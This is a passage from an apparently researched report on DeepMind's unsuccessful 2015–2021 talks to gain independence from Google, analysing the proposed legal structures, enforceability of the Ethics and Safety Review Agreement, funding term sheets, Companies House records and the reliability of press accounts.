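DeepMind would also have needed Google's cooperation to change its legal form. DeepMind Technologies Limited has shares, so it couldn't simply have become a company limited by guarantee. The founders would probably have had to set up a new company and have the old one transfer its technology, contracts and other assets to it. The old company's directors were Google's nominees, and Google could have forbidden the transfer even if they had approved it.

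After the transfer, Google could not have taken the lab back by a shareholder vote, but it could still have stopped funding it. A company without shares can't raise money by selling them or offer its researchers stock, which would have made it harder to compete for staff. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hoffman pledged $1 billion towards a spin-off. That would have covered only about 18 months of losses at the 2019 rate of about $660 million a year, even if Alphabet had kept buying DeepMind's services. To be independent, the new company would have needed a long funding contract that Google could not cancel whenever the trustees refused its requests.

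The exclusive licence could have undone most of the other protections. An exclusive licence normally prevents anyone but the licensee, even the owner, from using the technology. If Alphabet's licence had covered AGI, the trustees would have owned a system that only Alphabet could use. They would have needed a right to withhold dangerous technology, or to end the licence if Alphabet misused it. Alphabet would presumably have resisted both, since the licence was its main return on the money it would spend.

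The plan may also have been less radical than its name. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had explored "different structures within the Alphabet group", in a statement quoted in The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). A company limited by guarantee can legally be a subsidiary, for example if Alphabet is a member with the right to appoint most of its directors, but Alphabet would then have controlled it. The spokesperson may, however, have been playing down how much independence the founders had wanted.

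### Google's plan to divide the lab

Mallaby describes a counter-plan from Google, under which it would have taken the Applied division and released only DeepMind's researchers. According to The Verge, Google objected that a nonprofit structure made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. The counter-plan would have met this objection because Google would have kept the people who knew how to turn the research into products.

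The board of the new research company could have decided what its scientists studied and perhaps what they published, but Google would have decided how to use anything it received from them. This arrangement is common in ordinary research, as when universities license their discoveries to companies. It suits AGI much less well, because the founders worried about whether to use such a system and who should control it.

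Research would also have been hard to separate from application. The division is fairly clear when engineers have to adapt a laboratory method to cool a data centre, but a large language model may already be most of the product once researchers have trained it. The separation would have offered little protection if Google had kept the right to use everything the research company made, but without that right Google would have been paying for research it might never be able to use.

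Google could carry out its half of the plan without anyone's agreement. It took over DeepMind's health team in November 2018 without creating an independent research company in return, and it could presumably have done the same with the rest of Applied. The founders would have gained only if Google had let the researchers become independent, with enough money and computing power to continue.

The plan would also have affected the founders differently. Suleyman ran Applied, so his staff would have stayed with Google, while Hassabis and Legg might have had a research lab of their own. This could have caused trouble even if none of them was selfish, since each could have believed that his part of DeepMind most needed protection.

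### Who could have enforced the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement?

According to Hodson's source, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement was a signed contract, unlike the proposed structures. But a contract can restrain a party only if someone is entitled and willing to enforce it. If the parties were Google and DeepMind Technologies Limited, Google's nominees ran the latter from January 2014.

| Possible claimant | Possible basis for suing Google | Main difficulty |
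|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Technologies Limited | It was presumably a party to the agreement | Google's nominees would decide whether to sue |
| The founders | They signed in their own names, or the agreement gave them rights | They worked for Google and might find it hard to show a financial loss |
| Members of the Ethics Board | The agreement gave them rights as outsiders | The parties may have excluded such rights |
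| DeepMind's former shareholders | A separate promise in the sale contract | They had sold their shares and received their money |
| The public | None | People generally can't enforce a contract made by others |

DeepMind's directors would normally decide whether it should sue. Google's nominees on the board still owed their duties to DeepMind, so they could not properly have ignored a breach just because Google asked them to. But only their fellow directors, who were also Google's nominees, or the shareholder, Google, could have held them to this. A shareholder can sometimes sue on a company's behalf when its directors refuse, which is called a derivative claim. Hodson described Google as DeepMind's "sole shareholder", so only Google could have brought such a claim, and the claim would have been against Google itself. Hassabis's position as chief executive would not have entitled him to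 bring one.

The parties to a contract can also usually agree to change or cancel it. If only Google and DeepMind had signed, Google could have arranged, without going to court, for DeepMind's directors to accept an amendment that moved control of AGI from the Ethics Board to Google. A clause requiring the consent of the founders or the Ethics Board would have prevented this, if they had a right to enforce it.

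The founders would have been in a much better position if they had signed in their own names. They could have asked for an injunction ordering Google to leave the technology under the Ethics Board's control, and a judge might have accepted that money would not be an adequate remedy. But they would have had to sue their employer, and might have settled in return for something else they wanted. The agreement would also have depended on three people staying interested for as long as it took to build AGI.

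Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, people who did not sign an English contract can also enforce one of its terms if the contract allows it, or if the term is meant to benefit them and the contract identifies them. Members of the Ethics Board might therefore have been able to sue, but commercial lawyers often exclude the Act. The board itself could not have sued unless it was a legal entity.

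The safest design would have given the technology, or at least a veto over its use, to a separate company or trust that Google did not control. That body could have sued Google without DeepMind's approval. The barristers who reportedly drew up the agreement would have known that Google was about to take over their client, so they may well have included such a provision. That would justify Hodson's phrase "solid legal backing". If the agreement was only a contract between Google and DeepMind, it would barely have bound Google, which controlled both parties after the acquisition.

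### Could the founders have walked out?

The founders could have resigned and started another lab, but they would have had to leave much of DeepMind behind. According to Mallaby, the obstacles included the staff's employment by Google, non-compete terms and the ownership of DeepMind's intellectual property.

Because Google employed the staff, gaining control of DeepMind Technologies Limited would not have brought the researchers along. Each would have had to resign from Google. A court would not have forced them to stay, but they might have had to serve notice and give up unvested shares. Any founder who recruited them while still employed by Google would have risked breaching his duties as an employee.

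English courts enforce non-compete terms only if they protect a legitimate business interest and go no further than is reasonable. The courts are usually stricter with terms in an employment contract than with promises by someone who has sold a business, because the buyer has paid for protection from the seller. DeepMind's founders were both employees and sellers, so Google could have had stronger terms with them than with their researchers, though promises made in a sale often expire after a few years. California, where Google has its headquarters, bans most non-compete terms for employees, but that would have been little help to people working in London.

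Google or its subsidiaries would also have owned the code, patents and trained models that DeepMind's staff produced at work. Departing researchers could have taken their skills and general knowledge, but not confidential methods. These limits would have delayed a new lab but not necessarily stopped it. For example, Sutskever left Google in 2015 and helped make OpenAI a serious competitor within a few years.

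DeepMind's lawyers also had a public-interest argument, according to Mallaby. It would probably have been most useful against the non-compete terms, because English courts consider the public interest when deciding whether such terms are reasonable. The founders could have argued that the public would suffer if one corporation could keep the leading AGI researchers from working anywhere else. Google could have replied that it was only asking researchers to wait an ordinary length of time before joining a competitor. The argument would have been much weaker on intellectual property. The public interest can sometimes excuse a person who reveals wrongdoing, but judges do not normally transfer a company's technology to former employees on the grounds that they might look after it better.

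One adviser reportedly thought that Google could refuse to let DeepMind go. The adviser was probably right legally, unless Google had already signed something that obliged it to agree. An owner does not have to sell a subsidiary or give it a new constitution just because its managers ask. According to Axios, DeepMind's lawyers and bankers spent three years pushing Google to let the lab go, which suggests that they too thought they needed its consent.

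## How did the independence talks run, and why did they fail?

DeepMind's leaders spent about six years trying to get the lab out of Google. They reached term sheets, which are usually non-binding summaries of a deal, in 2016 and 2018. Neither became a contract, and in April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. Google could refuse to let the lab go, and it had more reason to do so each year as AI became more important to its products. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* is the main source for the private meetings.

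### Harrison's suggestion

According to Mallaby, the talks grew out of a 2015 suggestion by Don Harrison, the Google lawyer who had been uneasy about the founders' terms at the time of the sale. He proposed making DeepMind a separate Alphabet company, an idea that became Project Mario. The inconclusive meeting at SpaceX in August gave the founders another reason to want something stronger than an ethics board.

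Harrison, one of Google's own advisers, raised the idea of making DeepMind an Alphabet company, so the founders' request seems less absurd than Google's later objections can make it sound. But he may have meant little more than a new reporting line, while the founders wanted the move to limit what their owner could do with AGI.

Hassabis and Page went through five rounds of negotiation before reaching a term sheet in the summer of 2016. By then Hassabis was in a strong bargaining position, because AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol in March and Page had already sided with him once, when Harrison warned against the terms of the sale.

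In November 2016, however, Pichai and David Drummond, Alphabet's chief legal officer, objected to the plan. Pichai ran Google, and he had written in the *2015 Founders' Letter*, published that spring, that computing was moving from a mobile-first world to an AI-first one. The plan would have removed the team that had just made Google famous for AI. Drummond probably shared some of Harrison's earlier doubts about promises that might stop a company from serving its shareholders, though this is an inference from his job.

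Hassabis had therefore spent five rounds persuading Page, the executive already most sympathetic to him. He may have had little choice, since Page was the closest thing he had to a boss. But Page would not have had to run Google without DeepMind, and his agreement did not bind the people who would.

### Five billion dollars from outside

DeepMind then looked for outside money. By January 2017, according to Mallaby, it planned to raise $5 billion, and Reid Hoffman had pledged $1 billion. Hoffman had helped to launch OpenAI only thirteen months earlier. Mallaby reports that Hassabis felt betrayed by this. If so, he either got over it quickly or needed the money enough to overlook it.

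At DeepMind's 2016 rate of loss, $5 billion would have lasted about thirty years. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reported that DeepMind lost £123.5 million, or roughly $162 million, that year. However, all of DeepMind's £40.2 million revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which might have stopped buying its services. Without that income, the money would have lasted about 23 years.

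Both estimates would soon have been out of date, because DeepMind's loss almost quadrupled between 2016 and 2018. But in January 2017 the founders could plausibly argue that the lab would not need Google's money for the foreseeable future.

The plan addressed only some of Google's concerns. If outsiders had funded DeepMind, Google could no longer have complained about financing a lab it did not control. But it would also have had a weaker claim to the research, which was what Pichai wanted to keep.

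*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that DeepMind's proposals included a partial spin-out. Alphabet would normally have kept some shares while new investors bought the rest. Those investors might have been more or less patient than Google. Anyone who invests a billion dollars usually wants either a say in the company or a prospect of selling it at a profit, and DeepMind's previous investors had sold it to Google. To rule out a second sale, the founders would have needed a company without shares, and the $5 billion would then have had to come as gifts, loans or payments for services.

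Pichai responded with his plan to keep the Applied division and release only the researchers. The founders did not take it.

### Aviemore

In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders gathered the staff at Aviemore, a resort in the Scottish Highlands, and announced the plan for independence. According to Mallaby, Google replied days later with a draft on which it had marked deletions and changes.

The founders took a risk by announcing the deal before Google had signed it. They may have believed that only details remained, hoped that Google would find it harder to back out once hundreds of people knew, or wanted to give restless researchers a reason to stay.

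If Hassabis's announcement was a pressure tactic, it put more pressure on him than on Google. The public did not hear of the talks until 2021, so Google got no bad publicity for changing the terms, but Hassabis now had to deliver what he had announced or explain to his staff why he couldn't. His best alternative was to keep negotiating.

The announcement also had no legal effect. The Companies House filing list shows that on 22 August, two months after Aviemore, DeepMind updated Alphabet's details as a "person with significant control", the register's term for whoever ultimately controls a company.

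DeepMind was also becoming more dependent on Alphabet. Business Insider found that DeepMind's costs almost tripled in 2017, as it spent more on staff and infrastructure. This made leaving Alphabet much more expensive in the same year that the founders were asking to do so.

### Fifteen billion dollars over ten years

The talks continued after the redlined draft. In 2018 DeepMind's leaders presented their case to Alphabet's board of directors, and a new term sheet reportedly promised the lab $15 billion over ten years.

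Press reports put DeepMind's loss for 2017 at £282 million, or about $367 million at $1.30 to the pound, so the promised funding was about four times as large as the loss. The filed accounts show a larger loss of £302 million for the year (DeepMind, 2018), and the lower figure is probably the loss before tax.

The loss also understates what Alphabet was spending on DeepMind, because other Alphabet companies paid for its services. DeepMind reported £103 million of this income and a loss of £470 million for 2018. The table adds the two amounts for each year and converts them at $1.30 to the pound.

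| Year | DeepMind's loss | Income from other Alphabet companies | Total in dollars | $1.5 billion as a multiple of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £123.5 million | £40.2 million | $213 million | 7.0 |
| 2017 | £302 million | £54.4 million | $463 million | 3.2 |
| 2018 | £470 million | £103 million | $745 million | 2.0 |

These totals are only a rough guide to what an independent DeepMind would have cost to run. According to Quartz, DeepMind's 2016 costs included a £41.1 million "management service fee" for things such as property and running its computer systems. An outside supplier might have charged more than Google did.

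The offer was huge by the standards of science. MacSurfer's *Alphabet’s DeepMind lost $572 million last year. What does it mean?* put the cost of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, at about $1 billion a year, and the offer would have given DeepMind 50% more than that.

The length of the funding commitment may have mattered even more to the founders than its size. Lanxon (2019) reported for Bloomberg that DeepMind had more than £1 billion of debt and written assurances of financial support for at least another year. A lab that has to ask its owner for money every year can't easily refuse the owner's requests, even if its board is independent. With ten years of guaranteed funding, DeepMind could have said no to Google and still paid its researchers the next year.

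However, a fixed sum would have become too small. By 2023, halfway through the ten years, DeepMind was billing other Alphabet companies about $1.9 billion a year, already more than the promised yearly average. An independent DeepMind would have had to ask Google for more or raise money elsewhere, just as the cost of training large models was rising fastest.

### How the second deal came apart

The 2018 deal unravelled after John Giannandrea, who had run both search and AI at Google, left for Apple in April. Mallaby's chronology puts his departure before the collapse but does not prove that it was the cause. It may have contributed in two ways. A term sheet depends on the people who agreed to it staying to turn it into a contract. Google also had to reorganize its AI research as soon as he left, which would have been an awkward time to give up DeepMind, its other large AI lab.

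The founders' plan relied on eminent outsiders, but Joe Tsai, a co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, also turned DeepMind down. He would not have been an obviously neutral choice, because Alibaba was developing its own AI.

Over the next two years the lab became less independent. It lost the Streams team to Google, and then Suleyman, who had pressed hardest for safeguards. In December 2019 Page and Brin gave up running Alphabet, and Pichai became its chief executive while still running Google.

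The last of these changes removed much of the reason for Project Mario in its original form. In 2015 an Alphabet company would have reported to Page and Brin instead of Google's management, but after December 2019 it would have reported to Pichai, who had objected to the plan three years earlier.

Google called off the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Slashdot excerpted. Hassabis described to staff an ethics board made up of executives. This was the Advanced Technology Review Council, which *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* calls Google's highest review board. DeepMind's spokesperson told The Verge that the lab had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

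### Google's case

Google's simplest argument, according to Singh's summary of the Journal's report, was that neither a partial spin-out nor a nonprofit structure made financial sense because it had bought DeepMind and was still covering its losses. AIwire's *DeepMind, Google’s AI Unit, Reports Big Loss* (2020) relayed a Financial Times report that Alphabet had also written off about $1.5 billion in loans and interest that DeepMind owed it. That is as much as the 2018 term sheet would have provided in an average year.

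Alphabet also had obligations to its shareholders, most of whom had no part in whatever Page promised Hassabis. Its directors would have had to explain why they were giving up control of a valuable lab and then paying it $15 billion. Google could also point out that the founders had sold DeepMind voluntarily.

Google also had a reasonable argument about accountability. Independent trustees who choose their own successors answer to hardly anyone, while Google has to deal with regulators, courts, customers and shareholders, although none of them is mainly concerned with the safety of AGI.

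Google could also have made a safety argument against independence, whether or not it did. If DeepMind had left, Google would still have had Google Brain and a strong commercial reason to build it up. Two large laboratories that had belonged to one company would then have been racing each other. Hassabis himself had hoped to keep AI development safe by gathering the best researchers in a single team.

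Later events partly supported Google's view that DeepMind needed a rich parent. Mallaby told Axios that the big surprise was how effectively "Google plus Demis counterpunched" against OpenAI with the Gemini models. But money did not keep the lab ahead for long. In August 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, which some people at the company attributed partly to low morale.

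The founders had a good answer to the argument about money. Google had acquired DeepMind partly by making promises about safety and autonomy, and by 2017 the ethics and safety board had apparently not met for almost two years, so the founders could fairly say that Google had not done everything it agreed to at the sale. Under the plan for a global interest company, Alphabet would also have kept an exclusive licence to the technology, so they were not asking Google to give it away.

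Because of that licence, the two sides were closer on money than they first appear. Google would have paid a lot and received the research, but it would have lost the right to decide what DeepMind worked on and when to release the results. The founders thought no single company should have that right over AGI.

### AI became too valuable to let go

The growing importance of AI to Google best explains the general direction of the talks. Page could discuss letting DeepMind go in 2015, when it was best known for AI that played Atari games. By 2021 Google was using AI throughout its products, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain to compete with ChatGPT.

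A weakness of this explanation is that DeepMind had still contributed fairly little to the products. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* mentions its work on Android battery life and data centre energy use, but describes the financial benefits as unclear. Google's own researchers, not DeepMind's, invented the technique behind today's language models. So Google was mostly protecting what DeepMind might produce later. That future work could still have been worth far more than the lab's losses, and owners are usually reluctant to give something up when they are unsure of its value.

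The rising value of AI also cannot explain the $15 billion term sheet in 2018, when Google already called itself an AI-first company. Someone at Alphabet must still have thought a deal was possible, or at least wanted DeepMind to think so.

### Page steps back

Page's gradual withdrawal from running Alphabet helps explain why that interest came to nothing. He and Brin held a majority of shareholder votes through special shares with ten votes each, so together they could probably have forced the plan through over Pichai's and Drummond's objections. Nobody else at Alphabet had both that power and a long record of indulging Hassabis.

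Page was chief executive until December 2019, well over three years after the first term sheet, so he had plenty of time to sign something. Either he had lost interest in the plan long before he left, or he was never willing to overrule Pichai for it. The founders may have mistaken his friendliness for a commitment.

### Could DeepMind threaten to leave?

DeepMind's threat to leave was weak, partly for the legal reason that Google employed the staff and owned the code. The threat also required Google to believe that Hassabis would rather go than stay, and he had good reasons to stay. The *Book review* on LessWrong describes him as someone who identifies as a pure scientist and also wants to play a pivotal role in the arrival of powerful AI. Leaving would have set back both ambitions for years. AlphaFold, which had its great success in November 2020 while the talks were still officially going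 on, used Google's computers.

Individual researchers could leave Google more easily than the lab could. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the people behind AlphaFold, John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, had recently left for Anthropic. They could take their skills with them, and Anthropic was ready to supply the computers.

Jeff Dean's departure from Google in August 2026 is an even closer comparison. According to Axios, he and three colleagues are starting Discovery Loop as an independent public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Google will invest in it and provide its cloud computing. Dean told the New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests.

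Google evidently accepts some independent labs with a public purpose. But Dean is taking only a few people, and Google keeps Gemini, whereas Project Mario would have removed a lab of several hundred people and everything they had built. DeepMind's founders might have got terms like Dean's in 2017 if they had been willing to leave almost everything behind and start again, but nothing suggests that they wanted to.

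### Changes of personnel

Executive departures explain when the talks failed better than why they failed. Giannandrea left just before the 2018 deal collapsed, and Suleyman's exit left DeepMind without its most persistent campaigner for the last year and a half of the talks. But people who opposed the plan left too, including Drummond, who retired from Alphabet in January 2020, and the talks still failed. If turnover had been the main problem, new executives could have resumed negotiations from the old term sheet.

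### Who would the independents have been?

Google had reason to doubt that independent directors would be independent or useful. Two of the outsiders at the SpaceX meeting had later backed a competitor, and the health panel and Google's own short-lived advisory council had both caused the company trouble.

People who understand advanced AI well enough to oversee it often work for a competitor, invest in one or hope to start one. People without such connections may have to rely on the lab to explain what it is doing. Both problems can be solved, since courts and central banks find qualified people without obvious conflicts. But recruiting them would have taken time, and Google would have had to trust them with something very valuable before seeing them at work.

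These doubts were probably not decisive. If Google had wanted the deal and worried only about the directors, it could have asked for a larger say in choosing them, but it ended the talks instead. On the published evidence, Google's interest in keeping the technology and its legal right to do so are enough to explain the failure. Page's withdrawal and the departures help explain why a deal that twice reached a term sheet went no further.

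### What the founders concluded

According to Mallaby, Hassabis and Suleyman both came to see the effort as futile. Hassabis now puts more weight on being able to influence the company's decisions about AI as it makes them than on legal structure.

Events at OpenAI lend his view some support. In November 2023 its board, which had no obligation to maximize profit, dismissed Sam Altman, then took him back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors had the legal power that DeepMind's founders had wanted for their own board, but it was not enough to keep Altman out.

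But the verdict is also convenient for both men. Hassabis is Alphabet's chief scientist and Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI business, so each would have to justify his job if he still thought that no single corporation should control AGI. The talks failed because Google would not agree to a binding structure, which is weak evidence that such a structure would have been useless if adopted.

One drawback of relying on private influence is that outsiders can't tell whether it was used or what it achieved. Hassabis had access to Google's decision-makers when the company dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025 and when it signed the Pentagon contract in April 2026. He may have argued against parts of either decision in private, or won concessions that nobody has reported.

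Google also decides who holds the seat. In August 2026 Hassabis handed day-to-day running of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai. Hassabis called this his own decision in a memo to staff quoted by Axios, and said he wanted time to "focus on the big picture and help influence what is to come". An engineer told Fortune that the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from him for a while. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Google can change such a policy, as DeepMind's founders had pointed out for six years.

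Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) also reported that Google said Hassabis's and Dean's moves were unconnected, although the company announced them on the same day.

### Hassabis's proposal of July 2026

A few weeks before he stepped down, Hassabis called on the United States to set up an outside standards body to test the most advanced AI models. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

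At first, companies would voluntarily give the body their models up to 30 days before release. It would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger seemed serious enough. Companies and universities with less advanced models would be exempt.

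The essay says only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, which is based partly on an interview with him, reports that independents would be in the majority. It adds that winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, would be among the independents, alongside people from industry and government. Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

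Hassabis has proposed another board of independents even though he considers his own attempt at independent oversight futile. A difference between the two plans may explain this. DeepMind's board would have required Google to give up power that its competitors kept. The standards body he proposes would apply to every leading lab, so Google would lose little ground by submitting to it, and if the tests became compulsory, no company could dissolve the body or ignore it. Hassabis told Axios that the heads of the other major labs agreed with the plan at a high level, which is more agreement than he ever got from Pichai and Drummond.

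The proposal still has weaknesses that also appeared in DeepMind's history. The testing body would probably get most of its money from the companies it tests, just as DeepMind paid for its health panel. Until the tests became compulsory, a company could withdraw whenever it found them inconvenient. The body would also have to find independent experts who understood the latest models, which was one of the difficulties with the nine-member board.

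The standards body would also have a different job, which is to check whether a model is dangerous before the public can use it. In the 2010s DeepMind's founders were at least as worried about one company owning AGI, even if the AGI was safe and obedient. Such a system could pass every test Hassabis describes. The slowdown power might delay it, but the essay doesn't address who would own it.

Hassabis was still arguing for outside oversight in October 2026, as chair of Google DeepMind. He told a conference in Dublin that the world would eventually need some sort of international standards body, with a certification process that could change quickly as the technology changed, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026).

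## How reliable are the accounts of the negotiations?

The published accounts are fairly reliable on DeepMind's finances and directors, which outsiders can check at Companies House, and on the broad course of the dispute with Google. They are much weaker on the terms of private deals and on people's motives. The evidence for the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, the strongest safeguard in any account, still comes from one anonymous person. A company with DeepMind's name and no shares, controlled by Alphabet, appeared on the Companies House register in August 2019, which gives some support to the accounts of the independence talks.

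### Hodson's figures and the register

Hodson's article is the easiest account to test because it contains many exact dates and sums.

| Hodson's claim | What the company's filings show | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010 | The company dates from 23 September and changed its name on 15 November | Wrong event |
| DeepMind raised £2 million | Shareholders had paid in £1,986,814 by September 2011 | Good |
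| Thiel contributed £1.4 million | Founders Fund III's shares would have cost about £1.03 million | Partial |
| DeepMind had plenty of cash before the sale | £31,986,975 in the bank on 31 December 2013 | Good |
| Hassabis's stock was probably worth about £100 million | His 20.9% stake would have earned about £82 million at a price of $650 million | Rather high |
| DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 | A loss of £302 million for the year | Close, if Hodson's figure is before tax |

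Hodson gave 15 November as the date of DeepMind's official founding, but Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* shows only a change of name that day. Hodson also describes Hassabis showing the DeepMind logo at a conference in August, before the company legally existed, and Hassabis did not become a director until December. The founding date therefore depends on whether one means the start of the project, the creation of the legal company or Hassabis's appointment as a director.

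This mistake suggests that Hodson, or someone who briefed him, had seen the register or a document based on it. A person relying on memory would more likely say "late 2010" than give the exact date of a name change.

A loan may explain part of the gap in Thiel's investment. DeepMind's 2011 accounts show that the company owed £270,445 that it did not have to repay within a year. If some of this was a loan from Thiel, his total would be closer to £1.4 million, but the balance sheet does not name the lender. Hodson may have been estimating what Hassabis's stock was worth in 2019, and its value could have risen if Google paid Hassabis partly in its own shares.

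Hodson was evidently careful with numbers, so he is less likely to have misreported what his sources told him. The sources themselves may still have been wrong, since a reporter who copies a balance sheet correctly can still be given a misleading description of a contract he has never seen.

Official statements are no more reliable when checked against the register. The DeepMind spokesperson's claim about the founders' board majority is the hardest to reconcile with it.

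### Two other checks

Mallaby wrote that it was hard for the founders to walk out partly because Google employed the staff. According to DeepMind's accounts for 2022, other Alphabet companies directly employed its workforce, which supports his claim. But the founders were considering a walkout several years earlier, and Google could have moved the staff's contracts since then. The accounts for 2016 to 2018 would be a better test.

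The changes to DeepMind's articles in January 2014 could be more revealing. In the Companies House filing list, one resolution from the end of that month covers both the articles and the appointment of a director on 24 January, the day Google took over. The articles therefore probably changed as part of the takeover, and not only in the weeks before. DeepMind's *Audited Financial Statements* (2015) also give 24 January as the date when the six old directors left and Google's three joined.

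If this resolution gave powers to an ethics board, it would be the first document to confirm any of the safeguards insiders have described.

### Has anyone confirmed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement?

Hodson learned the agreement's name and terms from one "person familiar with the transaction". His other source said that all three founders sat on the Ethics Board, which supports the claim that the board existed. But Hodson does not say whether that source had seen the contract or knew what powers it gave the board.

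Several outlets, including 9to5Google, Futurism and The Verge, repeated the claim, and all of them relied on Hodson. Futurism thought the technology might remain with Hassabis and his team, while The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* said the board "held ownership" of any AGI.

At least four publications therefore mention the agreement, but they all ultimately rely on the same anonymous person. The Verge also made the claim stronger by referring to ownership, whereas Hodson had written about control.

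None of the four authors best placed to confirm the agreement clearly does so in published excerpts or summaries. Metz and colleagues wrote that the founders demanded an independent board to oversee any AGI. This matches the subject of Hodson's contract, but the final terms may not have included that demand, and "oversee" is weaker than "control". Lessonist's summary of Olson's *Supremacy* calls the ethics board a condition of the sale and does not mention a separate contract. Suleyman's account of the global interest company is about a later plan. The full texts of *Supremacy*, *The Coming Wave* and Metz's *Genius Makers* are the obvious places to look for a second source.

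Mallaby provides the best support for a legally binding agreement, because he quotes Don Harrison, who was on Google's side. Harrison recalls doubting whether Google could legally accept the founders' terms, a doubt that would have made little sense if the board could only give advice. His recollection therefore suggests that Google signed something with legal force, but it does not establish that the contract covered AGI or gave a board the final say.

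The founders' behaviour is a reason to doubt Hodson's source. By 2015 they were seeking a new legal structure, partly to keep AGI out of the hands of a single corporation. It is unclear why they would have sought one if a signed contract already gave them "solid legal backing" to do this. They may have thought the contract would be hard to enforce against an owner that controlled DeepMind's statutory board. Or they may have wanted power over the lab's work before it built AGI, when the contract would not yet apply. The agreement may also have been weaker than Hodson's source claimed.

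DeepMind's response to Hodson slightly supports his account. The company answered his questions about Bracken's resignation and the hospital contracts but would not discuss the agreement in detail. If the agreement had not existed, the company could easily have denied it. But companies often refuse to discuss confidential contracts, and DeepMind would have had a reason not to correct a false report that it controlled its own AGI, since the report would have been good publicity.

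A binding contract of some kind probably existed, but it is much less certain that it gave the Ethics Board control of AGI. Nobody has reported whether the contract was still in force when the independence talks ended.

### When did the talks end?

According to the extract on Slashdot, The Wall Street Journal dated the end of the talks to late April 2021, when Hassabis told staff about it on a video call.

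Mallaby's published excerpts give a different impression. They describe the bargaining from 2015 to 2018 in detail, including the two term sheets, but cover little after 2019. DeepMind's lawyers and bankers reportedly spent three years pressing Google. If those years began in 2015 or 2016, they would have ended in 2018 or 2019, about two years before Hassabis spoke to the staff.

These accounts do not necessarily conflict. The lawyers and bankers may have finished most of their work by 2019, while the two companies kept the question formally open until 2021. Commercial talks often fade this way because neither side gains much by announcing a failure. If so, "six years of talks" fairly describes the time between Harrison's suggestion and Hassabis's announcement, though the bargaining was not continuous.

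The Journal's date for the formal end of the negotiations is probably right. Olson published her report less than a month after the video call, so her sources were recalling a recent event. Many employees were on the call, and any of them could have contradicted her. DeepMind's statement to The Verge, three days after the report appeared, did not dispute the date.

The excerpts therefore don't show whether Google made any further offers between 2019 and 2021, or whether Hassabis was still seriously asking for independence. Mallaby may have had fewer documents for this period, or he may have thought that a negotiation in which little happened would bore his readers.

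### DeepMind Labs Limited

Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED (12182055)* shows a company formed on 30 August 2019, in the period that Mallaby's excerpts mostly skip, to do research and experimental development. It is limited by guarantee, the legal form Suleyman had described for the global interest company.

DeepMind Labs was not independent. According to Companies House's *People for DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED (12182055)*, its first directors were Kenneth Yi, the Google attorney who also sat on the board of DeepMind Technologies, and Paul Manicle of Google's Dublin office. Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, a copy of its register entries, lists Alphabet as the company's first controller.

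Companies House's *People for DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED (12181850)* shows that DeepMind Holdings Limited gained the same two directors and corporate secretary on the same day. In early November, Holdings replaced Alphabet as the registered controller of both DeepMind Technologies, the existing laboratory, and DeepMind Labs, a new company without shares.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 August 2019 | DeepMind Labs and DeepMind Holdings get the same directors and secretary |
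| 24 October 2019 | DeepMind Technologies issues new shares worth £525 million |
| 4 November 2019 | Holdings becomes the registered controller of DeepMind Technologies |
| 6 November 2019 | Holdings becomes the registered controller of DeepMind Labs |
| Late April 2021 | DeepMind tells its staff that the independence talks are over, according to the Journal |
| 12 July 2021 | Yi and Manicle leave the board of DeepMind Labs, and Valentine Bohan becomes its only director |
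| June 2023 | DeepMind Labs appoints a liquidator, two months after the merger with Google Brain |
| March 2025 | DeepMind Labs ceases to exist |

Alphabet may have set up DeepMind Labs to receive some of the laboratory's work if the two sides reached a deal. The dates fit this fairly well. The company was registered while the talks were still officially open, changed directors within three months of their end, and closed after the merger had made a separate DeepMind even less likely. If that was the purpose, someone at Alphabet still took the nonprofit idea seriously enough in August 2019 to pay lawyers to register a company. This purpose would also fit the DeepMind spokesperson's later comment that the structures DeepMind had explored were "within the Alphabet group".

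These changes may have more ordinary explanations. Large companies create subsidiaries for tax, accounting and many other reasons. The £525 million share issue listed by CompTrack suggests that Alphabet was reorganizing DeepMind's finances at the time. DeepMind was making heavy losses and needed the money whether or not it was going to become independent. The change of directors in July 2021 could also have been routine, since Manicle and Yi both stayed on the board of Holdings.

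DeepMind Labs' own filings could help decide between these explanations. Its articles, which every new company has to register, would show who its members were and how they could appoint directors. Its full accounts, filed in 2021 and 2022, should show whether it ever had money, staff or technology. Until someone compares these documents with the plans that Suleyman and Mallaby describe, the company's link to the talks remains a plausible inference.

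### Claims that depend on one side's memory

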